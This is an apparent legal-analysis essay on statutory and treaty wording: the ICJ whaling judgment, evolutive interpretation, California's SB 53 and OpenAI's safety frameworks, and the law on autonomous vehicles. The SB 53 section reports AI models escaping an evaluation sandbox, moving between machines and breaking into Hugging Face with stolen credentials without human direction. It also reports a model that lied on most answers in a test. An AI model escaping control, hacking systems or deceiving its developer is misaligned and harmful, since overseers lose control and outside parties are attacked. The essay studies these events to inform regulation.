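In his dissenting opinion, Judge Owada (2014) made the fullest case for leaving the decision to the state. The convention lets each government authorise research, and the commission's Scientific Committee can criticise that research but can't block a permit. At the 1946 conference, a delegate proposed requiring governments to consult the commission first, but the conference didn't adopt the proposal. On this view, judges should check whether a state followed the procedure, acted in good faith and was doing what is generally accepted as research. They should presume good faith unless the other side has conclusive evidence against it.

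Owada also asked whether the Court was judging legal or scientific reasonableness. He argued that the treaty left the legal question mainly to the state, and that judges weren't competent to assess the scientific one. He traced Japan's "objectively reasonable" test to a World Trade Organization ruling, which told panels not to replace a state's scientific assessment with their own. He complained that the majority had used a test meant to limit judges' review to expand it instead.

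He seems to be right about where the formula came from, but the findings that hurt Japan most required little biology. The figure of 131 whales came from Japan's own plan, and a witness called by Japan described the six-year period as arbitrary. A judge doesn't need to know how to design a whale survey to see that a plan fails by its own calculations. Owada's objection is stronger against the Court's remarks on how long a research programme should run and how much its scientists should cooperate with others, since those are views about good scientific practice.

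Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham*, argued that the words "for purposes of" require a court to examine a state's actual aims. He saw no obvious mismatch between JARPA II's stated aims and its methods, and thought the majority had wrongly presumed against Japan. The Court did expect Japan to explain its choices, and held it against Japan when explanations were missing. This is hard on a sovereign state, but only Japan knew how it had chosen its target of 850 minke whales.

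*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) calls it paradoxical that a programme could be scientific research but not "for purposes of" research. The paradox mostly disappears if a programme collects real data but kills far more animals than the data require. Even so, that would be a reason to reject only the excess killing, whereas the Court found that the permits as a whole fell outside Article VIII. Yusuf also argues that the bans on commercial whaling shouldn't apply because nobody had shown that JARPA II was commercial.

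### What Japan did next

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. Australia had also asked for an order against any future whaling that wasn't for research. The Court thought this unnecessary, since the treaty already forbade such whaling, and said it expected Japan to take account of the judgment when considering future permits. *Landmark Ruling on Whaling from the International Court of Justice* describes conflicting reports from Japan afterwards. According to the first, Japan would comply wholeheartedly, while later ones suggested it would halt briefly and then start a new research programme that would also kill whales.

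Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It returned the following season with a new programme, NEWREP-A, which had a target of 333 minke whales a year and excluded the other two species JARPA II had targeted. The new target was about 60 per cent below the old one, but more than three times what JARPA II had caught in 2012–13. An expert panel convened by the whaling commission said the proposal hadn't demonstrated a need to kill whales, but Japan went ahead.

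The Court's test left room for this. A state chooses its stated aims, and a judgment that lists the weak points of one research plan helps the state's scientists write the next, much as British tax advisers learned from the schemes that judges struck down. NEWREP-A might still have failed the test, but no court ever applied the test to it. Japan's 2007 declaration, which the International Court of Justice quoted, accepted the Court's jurisdiction over "all disputes" arising since 1958 that the parties hadn't settled by other peaceful means. In October 2015 Japan replaced it with a declaration that excludes disputes about research on living resources of the sea, or about their conservation, management or exploitation.

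The commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and in December 2018 Japan announced that it was leaving the convention. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019. The next day its whalers began hunting commercially in Japan's own waters, and they stopped going to the Antarctic.

Japanese whaling in the Southern Ocean did eventually end, as Australia wanted. It is hard to know how much the judgment contributed, because the commission's vote was the more immediate cause of Japan's exit from the treaty. The words "for purposes of scientific research" held up well in court, but Japan could withdraw its consent to being sued and then leave the treaty. A company can't escape a domestic statute that way unless it leaves the market.

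### Words overtaken by technology

The phrase in Article VIII meant much the same in 2014 as it had in 1946. Judges have to apply other treaty terms to things that didn't exist, or hardly existed, when states agreed on the wording. Reading a generic term to cover such things is called evolutive interpretation.

An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua all of the San Juan river along part of its border with Costa Rica, and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate there "con objetos de comercio". By the time the two states went to court, Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists. Nicaragua read the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would allow boats to carry goods but not tourists. Costa Rica read it as "for purposes of commerce".

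In the International Court of Justice's *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the Court sided with Costa Rica on "objetos" and gave "comercio" its present meaning, which includes services such as carrying passengers, whatever the word had covered in 1858. The Court reasoned that states using a generic term must know that its meaning is likely to change. If their treaty is also meant to last indefinitely or for a very long time, a court will presume that they intended the meaning to change over time. Costa Rica also wanted to send police boats along the river, but the Court refused because police work isn't commerce, even in the word's present meaning.

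Judge Leonid Skotnikov reached the same result on tourists without presuming anything about 1858. Nicaragua had tolerated and regulated the tourist boats for at least a decade, and he thought this practice showed that the two states agreed on what the treaty meant. This argument is safer where the facts support it, because it depends on what the states did.

Five months later the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body cited the river case in a dispute about music. When China joined the organisation in December 2001, it promised to let foreign companies distribute music through joint ventures with Chinese ones. Its list of commitments calls this "sound recording distribution services". *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) recounts that the United States read the phrase to cover recorded sound "whether as a physical or non-physical product". China argued that it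 had agreed to open the market for physical products such as CDs, and that online music was a different service. China lost before the panel and on appeal, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) celebrated the result as a victory for America's creative industries.

In the World Trade Organization's *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the Appellate Body reasoned that "sound recording" and "distribution" are generic enough that what they cover can change over time, and that China's commitments have no end date. It added that if each commitment kept the meaning its words had when a country joined, countries that joined at different times could make the same promise in the same words and owe different things. The wording also mattered, because "sound recording" describes what people buy rather than what it is stored on. It could therefore cover downloads, which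 a promise about compact discs could not have done.

The main objection to evolutive interpretation is that it gives a state a larger duty than it agreed to. China invoked an old principle that doubtful treaty terms should be read in whichever way burdens the state least, a rough equivalent of the rule of lenity. The Appellate Body answered that, even if the principle applied in trade law, there was no room for it in this case. Nicaragua had argued that limits on its sovereignty over the river should be read narrowly, and the Court didn't accept that as a general rule either.

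The whaling judges also disagreed about whether a treaty's meaning can change over time. Australia and New Zealand argued that the convention had evolved as people came to value whales for their own sake. Judge Owada called this "tantamount to an attempt to change the rules of the game", since members had agreed to be bound only by amendments they didn't object to. Judge Yusuf also voted for Japan, but he thought the Court should have read Article VIII in the light of the moratorium and the whale sanctuary. The majority called the convention an "evolving instrument" but held that amendments couldn't alter its object and purpose. It also refused to treat commission resolutions that Japan hadn't supported as an agreement about the treaty's meaning.

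The objection seems much stronger for whaling than for music. A downloaded song is still a sound recording, people were already getting music online when China joined, and China could have written "on physical media" into its list. But protecting whales because people treasure them is a different aim from the convention's stated one of conserving stocks so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. It also matters who bears the duty. The US Supreme Court declined to read "vehicle" as covering an aeroplane when a man's liberty depended on it, but a government that signs a treaty with no end date has lawyers to warn it that the words may later cover more.

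## "Long-range autonomy" and California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but contains few rules about how to make an AI model safe. A dispute under the law can therefore depend on how the company worded its framework. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and OpenAI had replied that the watchdog had misinterpreted it.

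### A law that enforces the company's own text

Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, responds when a model reaches one, and manages risks from using its models internally. The statute doesn't say what the thresholds or responses should be. A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The company may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A California State Assembly committee analysis called this "a very light-touch approach".

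A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

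None of these definitions depends on whether the company has released the model. A prototype that no customer will ever use is a frontier model if its developer trained it with enough computing power, so the EU argument about models not yet "placed on the market" has no equivalent here.

### Two columns of one table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

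A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risk that comes with each level of capability in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against the model itself acting contrary to its developer's wishes, rather than against a malicious user. The safeguards entry has no condition about autonomy.

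The risk column says that models able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring, in conjunction with "a Long-range Autonomy capability", could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The framework defines that capability as being able to carry out, without a human directing it, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, based its claim on the safeguards column. The model was rated High for cyber capability, and OpenAI was using it internally without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were required only when high cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated. OpenAI had already said this in a system card note that called the framework's wording "ambiguous"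 and gave the company's "intended meaning". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI more or less conceded the rest. In the system card, it acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal deployment. So the allegation depended on whether the autonomy condition was really there.

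### Testing both readings

The wording better supports the Midas Project's reading. Other entries in the safeguards column include explicit conditions, such as applying only "before external deployment", but this one doesn't mention autonomy. An appendix on misalignment safeguards also supports that reading. It lists several claims that OpenAI could make to show that a model is safe enough, and one is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI has to support that claim with evaluations. If a lack of autonomy exempted a cyber model from the requirement, OpenAI wouldn't need to make the claim about such a model.

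At least one outsider had read the framework this way before the interpretation mattered in practice. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" among the consequences of High cyber capability.

OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the document. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and in a later section OpenAI explains that it first identifies the plausible ways a risk could arise in a given deployment and then picks safeguards for each. If the misalignment risk in the High row arises only with autonomy, a model without autonomy doesn't need the safeguard. OpenAI could also cite a second table, where the response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capability. That entry would be redundant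 for cyber models if High capability alone triggered the safeguards. It would still add a requirement for biology models, though, because the High row for biology includes no misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI's version plausibly describes what the drafters intended, but it fits their wording poorly. A court that interprets text by its purpose might accept it, except that the people explaining the purpose work for the accused company, and they explained it in the document that launched the model. US courts do not defer to an interpretation that an agency adopts for a lawsuit, and a company's interpretation of its own promise surely deserves no more deference. OpenAI might object that it is unfair to penalise anyone under unclear words, but that argument exists to protect people who had no say in the wording, and OpenAI wrote this promise itself.

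SB 53 bans companies from making materially misleading statements about their compliance, but the ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An honest belief in the narrower reading would therefore help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public. The statute has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework.

### Judging autonomy without a settled measure

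Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone still has to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or fixed threshold for this. It said it "had to lean on proxy evaluations", such as a benchmark of tasks done in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

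The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, contrary to instructions. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

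The more telling problem is that OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no good way to rule that out either. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would have been required on either reading.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When she wrote about the dispute again in July, she reported no action by the office.

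### Had a model already reached "Critical"?

By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, apparently operating for days without anyone directing them. It was no longer plausible that OpenAI's best models lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin went further, arguing that the unreleased model involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026).

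A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" at that point until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

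Johnston himself saw a difficulty with the first test, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The incident also involved only one escape and one victim, which falls short of "many" systems.

The critics have a stronger case under the second test. Nobody had suggested Hugging Face as a target, and the models' only goal was to do well in an evaluation. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card had described a "hardened" target as one with defences and monitoring that might disrupt an attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, so it seems to qualify. OpenAI's best defence would be that the attack was not "novel", because stealing credentials is an old technique, even if no human planned this use of it.

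OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. Two weeks later, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came closest to an answer by stating that previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", had been assessed as High. Sol was the weaker of the two models OpenAI had originally described, and the post doesn't mention the stronger one.

According to the same post, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had taken over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. This is close to the kind of evidence Johnston thought might be missing in July.

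OpenAI slowed down, but whether it halted development is debatable. After the break-in, it paused training of its latest models for two weeks. From 7 August it paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that some of Astra's training and testing continued. The largest training run restarted on 28 August. A critic would say that "halt further development" means halting all of it. OpenAI could reply that the promise lasts only until it has "specified" the standards, which it could do in an afternoon. That reading fits the wording but leaves very little of the promise. The framework does, however, separately require adequate safeguards during development.

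The 2025 framework also said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the document, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version.

### Which document is the framework?

In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she called the document voluntary. Between those statements, in May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53. The new document repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, as "Tier 3", but omits the promise to halt development. It also repeats the definition of High but omits the requirement of misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which the Midas Project had relied on. In place of both, OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate" mitigations.

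OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The attorney general could argue that it still counts as a framework under SB 53, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI would answer that the statute requires one published framework and that it has said which one. A ruling for the attorney general would give companies a reason to stop making voluntary promises, while a ruling for OpenAI would let them keep their detailed promises in a document that the state can't enforce. It isn't clear which document was OpenAI's California framework in February. If it wasn't the Preparedness Framework, the Midas Project's allegation may have had no legal force.

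Anthropic had earlier separated its compliance framework from its safety policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thin compliance framework with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy was not covered by the law, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had given in to it.

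xAI set a precise threshold, promising not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

Gallagher reports Dean Ball's opposing view that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball may be right about the policymakers, but the law rewards vagueness, because a company that promises "appropriate" measures usually can't be caught breaking its promise, as it could be if the promise were exact. The British companies that practised creative compliance had less freedom, because they had to work around definitions that somebody else had written.

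### A break-in that injures nobody

SB 53 also requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The legislature defined this term itself, in four clauses. The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of those clauses because it injured nobody.

| What the clause covers | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Not covered. The models entered other people's systems, and nobody was hurt |
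| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Not covered, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

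A lawyer for the state might still argue that the second clause covers any harm from a model's unsupervised cyberattack, however small, because the risk materialised as soon as the model carried out the attack. The statute does call for liberal construction. But to accept this argument, a court would have to ignore the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The fourth clause does not require an injury. It applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The statute's exception is narrower than that, because it appears only in the fourth clause and covers only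 evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would escape.

OpenAI has a stronger defense in the word "deceptive." By KQED's account, the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service and moved from machine to machine until they found one with internet access. Breaking into systems this way isn't deceiving their owner. Using stolen credentials might be, but the credentials KQED mentions were used against Hugging Face, and the clause covers only deception of the developer. KQED is therefore probably right that OpenAI didn't have to report, though for a different reason.

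The act's whistleblower section defines "critical safety incident" separately. Its clause on model weights also covers damage to property, and the definition includes general-purpose models below the computing threshold. An employee could therefore be protected as someone responsible for managing incidents, even if the company had no duty to report them.

A developer must file any required report within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the period runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

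In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier but now wanted the law to require monitoring during training and testing for events such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards may be needed. The proposal would cover this break-in because it applies to the conduct itself, whether or not anyone is injured. SB 53 already provides for an annual review of some of its definitions, starting by January 2027, but the review covers only "frontier model" and the two terms for developers, not the definition of an incident.

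### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes large developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. It uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million but allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer with a model in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline. The faster reporting helps regulators only if the event counts as an incident, and a company's lawyers will have less time to decide whether it does.

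Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed the Preparedness Framework in February 2026 would have had to choose between the two readings, and nobody outside the company had that job. Gallagher objects that an audit is only as good as the standard it applies, and that Anthropic would probably pass one based on its compliance framework. She would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as one does for American accounting. That would stop companies from choosing their own wording, though companies have often stretched the meaning of accounting rules written by outsiders too.

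## "Autonomous" vehicles that still have a driver

On 14 December 2016, Uber launched a self-driving service in San Francisco, using Volvos with an employee in the driver's seat. The company had no state permit to test autonomous vehicles and said it didn't need one because the cars weren't autonomous. Nine years later, OpenAI similarly argued that its coding model lacked long-range autonomy.

### Uber in San Francisco and Arizona

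An older version of California's Vehicle Code, kept by the legislation database LegiScan, defined an autonomous vehicle as one with built-in autonomous technology, meaning technology with "the capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human. The definition excluded cars whose driver-assistance features, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, couldn't drive the car without a human.

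According to KQED, Uber argued that its cars still required an operator and so didn't meet the definition. Rappler reported that Uber also said the cars were no more autonomous than Teslas with the optional "autopilot" feature, and nobody asked Tesla owners for a test permit.

Uber's reading of "capability" was possible, since nobody could yet leave its cars to drive alone. But the same section of the code allowed companies to test autonomous vehicles only with a driver in the seat, monitoring the car and ready to take over. If a car with a human monitor didn't count as autonomous, those testing rules would have applied to no cars. Uber's comparison with Tesla was a better point, because both companies' cars steered themselves while a human watched.

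The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop on the day of the launch (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*). Two days later Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving work, said the cars would stay on the road because the company disagreed with the department's "legal interpretation" (Fortune, 2016, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*). On 21 December the department revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. It said it had issued them improperly because they didn't mark the cars as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). The DMV was assuming that its own reading of the definition was right, but Uber could go to court if it disagreed. Uber stopped the service instead, and no court ruled on what "capability" meant.

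*Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (Auto Rental News, 2016) reported that Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and welcomed them "with open arms". In March 2018, one of Uber's cars was driving itself through Tempe when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her about six seconds earlier. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

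The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but doesn't punish anyone, found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. It also faulted Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber's argument in San Francisco and the outcome in Arizona both rest on the idea that whoever has to watch the road is the driver.

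### The SAE levels

Engineers describe driving automation with a scale published by SAE International, a standards body.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system at any moment |
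| 3 | Drives, within set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives within set conditions, and stops safely if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

For lawyers, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A car may move in exactly the same way at both levels, but Level 2 requires a human to supervise it and Level 3 does not.

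Under the standard, a feature's level depends on what its maker designed the production version to do, not on how well it performs. A prototype of a Level 4 system is therefore still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, which would have defeated Uber's argument. But if a maker designs a feature for supervised use, it is Level 2 however far it can drive without help. Senate Bill 500, which the California Legislature considered in its 2021–22 session, tied "autonomous vehicle" to Levels 3, 4 and 5. That closed Uber's escape route and gave makers another, since the maker knows its own design intent better than anyone and has an interest in how it describes it. (The EU AI Act has a similar weakness where a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider says.)

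Tesla's Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system, so Tesla could sell it in California without an autonomous-vehicle permit. Yet before 2019 the company aired a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". After a fatal crash in Florida, a jury considered both descriptions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened next. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour on that road and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian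 and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla's lawyers argued in a post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025) that McGee alone caused the crash. He had one hand on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, they wrote, and no car in existence "would have stopped when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" McGee's own statements support this account. He told the police "I was driving" and later testified that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's.

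The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had enabled McGee to stop watching the road. In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on a two-lane county road. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use. McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

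How hard a driver presses the accelerator can matter in such cases. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the accelerator 20 per cent of the way, and that McGee hadn't pressed it further, but they disputed which functions were still working. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a later crash in Texas that killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way and "overrode" Autopilot.

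The Florida jury didn't have to decide whether the Model S was autonomous. One of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether a product performs as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test, the Level 2 label and the name "Autopilot" are only evidence of what people should expect. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial. According to Stempel (2025), she held that McGee's admitted carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

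In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of this was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

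Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July, the Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla, joined by the trade association NetChoice. They object that the award holds a 2019 car to current industry standards. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek. The cut would still leave Tesla owing about $170 million in total.

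The objection about standards has some merit, because a company can't design for expectations nobody had yet. But it is harder to call the plaintiffs' complaint about the road hindsight, because it relied on a limit that Tesla itself had written into the manual.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's DMV challenged the names of Tesla's features. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021 and described a system designed for "short and long-distance trips with no action required" from the person in the driver's seat.

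Since SAE levels depend on design intent, that description could be read as a claim to Level 4 or 5, which would have put Tesla under the permit rules. Instead, the department accused Tesla in November 2023 of misleading advertising, saying the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when they were advertised and still couldn't. The same limitation kept the cars outside the permit rules and, in the department's view, made the advertising misleading.

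Tesla first answered that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also claimed a free-speech right to use them (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023)). An administrative law judge sided with the department, writing that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

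The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot", after which only the dealer licence would be at risk. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

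Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. Tesla argues in its complaint, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that the features don't make the car autonomous. It also says the department called no consumers as witnesses and relied mostly on one law professor.

The evidence of confusion in the Florida case was also mixed. The plaintiffs' expert had no study showing that the name confused drivers. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Even a small share of mistaken drivers can kill people, though a company could fairly say that most people understood. The federal safety regulator had concluded that "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests "drivers not being in control".

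Buyers who want their money back have had less success. In October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). Later that month a court in Seoul rejected refund claims from 88 owners. According to Colliander's *Domstol* (2026), the court held that the Full Self-Driving package had never promised a car that needed no human, and that Tesla had already delivered some of the package's features. The Korean and California results can both be right, because the Korean judges were deciding what a contract had promised and the California department was deciding whether advertising could mislead.

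### What changed in 2025 and 2026

California has since rewritten its testing regulations. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) defined a test vehicle as one that needs a human "to continuously supervise" its driving. Under the DMV's new *Order to Adopt*, the presence of a person who monitors the car and can take over "shall not affect" whether it is a test vehicle, which closes the loophole Uber tried to use.

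The new definition also covers a vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5, so a company can't exempt its prototype by showing that it doesn't yet drive well enough to reach those levels. The department may use any relevant information to decide what level a feature has reached, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources. A maker's own label is therefore no longer conclusive, and its advertisements could be used as evidence against it.

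A company in Uber's position could still argue that its car is not an autonomous vehicle, because the preceding sentence requires one to be "capable of operating without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person and does not mention goals. The department would answer that "or designed with the goal" would then have no effect, and it should win. Applying the phrase to Tesla is harder. An opponent could say that the company's declared goal is a car that needs no driver, so every car with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is covered. Tesla would answer that the rule concerns the design of the feature in the car, not the company's ambitions. Tesla's reading fits the SAE standard better.

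California's Assembly Bill 1777 and the new regulations also let police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks traffic law in autonomous mode, since police can't ticket a driver who isn't there. This doesn't help with a Level 2 car, whose driver still gets the ticket.

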